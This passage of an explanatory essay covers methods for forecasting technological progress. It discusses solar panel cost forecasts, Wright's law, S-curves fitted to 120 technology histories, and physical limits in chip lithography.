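The range forecast for 2030 is very wide, but Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. Someone planning a power station can use that figure without knowing the technology's limit. In 2024 large buyers paid around 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars, which is just inside the range forecast for 2030. Part of the drop in price reflected overproduction in China, where many manufacturers were selling at a loss.

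The method has been fairly reliable in tests on past data, but it probably understates the risk of a plateau. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was therefore less likely to be in the sample. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This would be expected if some of them were maturing, though few forecasts covered such long periods.

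Fast-improving technologies were also the least predictable. For DNA sequencing, a typical yearly shock raised or lowered the cost by a factor of about 2.3. Long-range forecasts for the technologies that interest Kurzweil most therefore need the widest margins of error.

### When production stops growing

Wright's law can give some warning of a slowdown. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived similar margins of error for its forecasts and tested them on 51 products. They found that it usually forecasts about as well as Moore's law, but the two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially.

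Suppose that a product's unit cost falls 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles, and that this total has been doubling every three years. If the market then fills up and factories make the same number each year, the next three 20 percent cuts take about 4.3, 8.7 and 17 years. The cost begins to level off even though engineers learn as much from each doubling as before. Some bends can therefore be anticipated by checking whether the market is nearly full, which is often easier than predicting when inventors will run out of ideas.

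Forecasting costs from production works only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues point out that cheaper products sell better, so part of the relationship may come from lower costs raising production. Their tests also assumed that future production was known, whereas a real forecaster has to predict it.

### Learning from 120 histories

A forecaster with little data on a new technology can use the growth histories of older ones. Wagenvoort fitted a single asymmetrical curve to 120 such histories, adjusting its steepness and ceiling for each technology, and it accounted for nearly 95 percent of the variation. Wagenvoort then used these shared patterns as a starting point and adjusted them to fit the data on each new technology. In tests on past data, outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges about as often as they should.

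For solar power, the method gives a middle forecast of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050. That is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, meaning what is left after losses such as heat from car engines. If demand for energy did not grow in the meantime, solar power would reach Kurzweil's target about two decades late. The 90 percent range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, a factor of 36, even with decades of data on solar power.

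These ranges reflect the uncertainty better than a single fitted ceiling, but the method can't show whether growth must end, because Wagenvoort included only histories that covered a complete S-curve. Every technology in the collection had therefore levelled off. The histories also mostly track how widely people used a technology, so they provide little evidence about how good it could become.

### Evidence from outside the curve

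A known physical limit is the best evidence of an approaching bend, provided that everything in the calculation is physical. In optical lithography, k1 can't go below 0.25 when chipmakers expose a layer only once. With today's wavelength and lenses, that gives a resolution of 0.036 microns, compared with the 0.04 they already achieve. Engineers could therefore see that single exposure could improve resolution by only about another 10 percent. The limit applied only to that method, and circuits kept shrinking because chipmakers began exposing a layer several times, which costs more, and then adopted extreme ultraviolet light.

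The next check is whether a successor already works outside the laboratory. X-ray lithography was well funded, but it needed a particle accelerator as its light source and fragile masks drawn at the same size as the circuit. Once customers are paying for a successor, a limit on the old method matters much less. The change can still be gradual. EE Journal correctly predicted that chipmakers would at first use extreme ultraviolet light only for the most difficult layers and keep their older machines for the rest.

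Falling research productivity gives an earlier warning of the bend but predicts its date poorly. A lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s, $2 million to $3 million in the early 1990s, and more than $150 million once it used extreme ultraviolet light. Henderson's chart of performance against research effort had begun to flatten by the end of the 1980s, as the theory of S-curves predicts. Circuits kept shrinking for another three decades because chipmakers kept paying for more expensive machines. When research productivity is falling, the date of the bend depends largely on how long budgets can keep growing.

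A forecaster has good reason to expect a bend, even if the curve is still straight, when a physical limit is close, no successor is in commercial use and research costs are rising rapidly. But all of these signs seemed to be present in lithography in 1994, and a forecast based on them would have been wrong by decades, because the supposed limit of 0.2 microns depended on lenses and resists that engineers could still improve.
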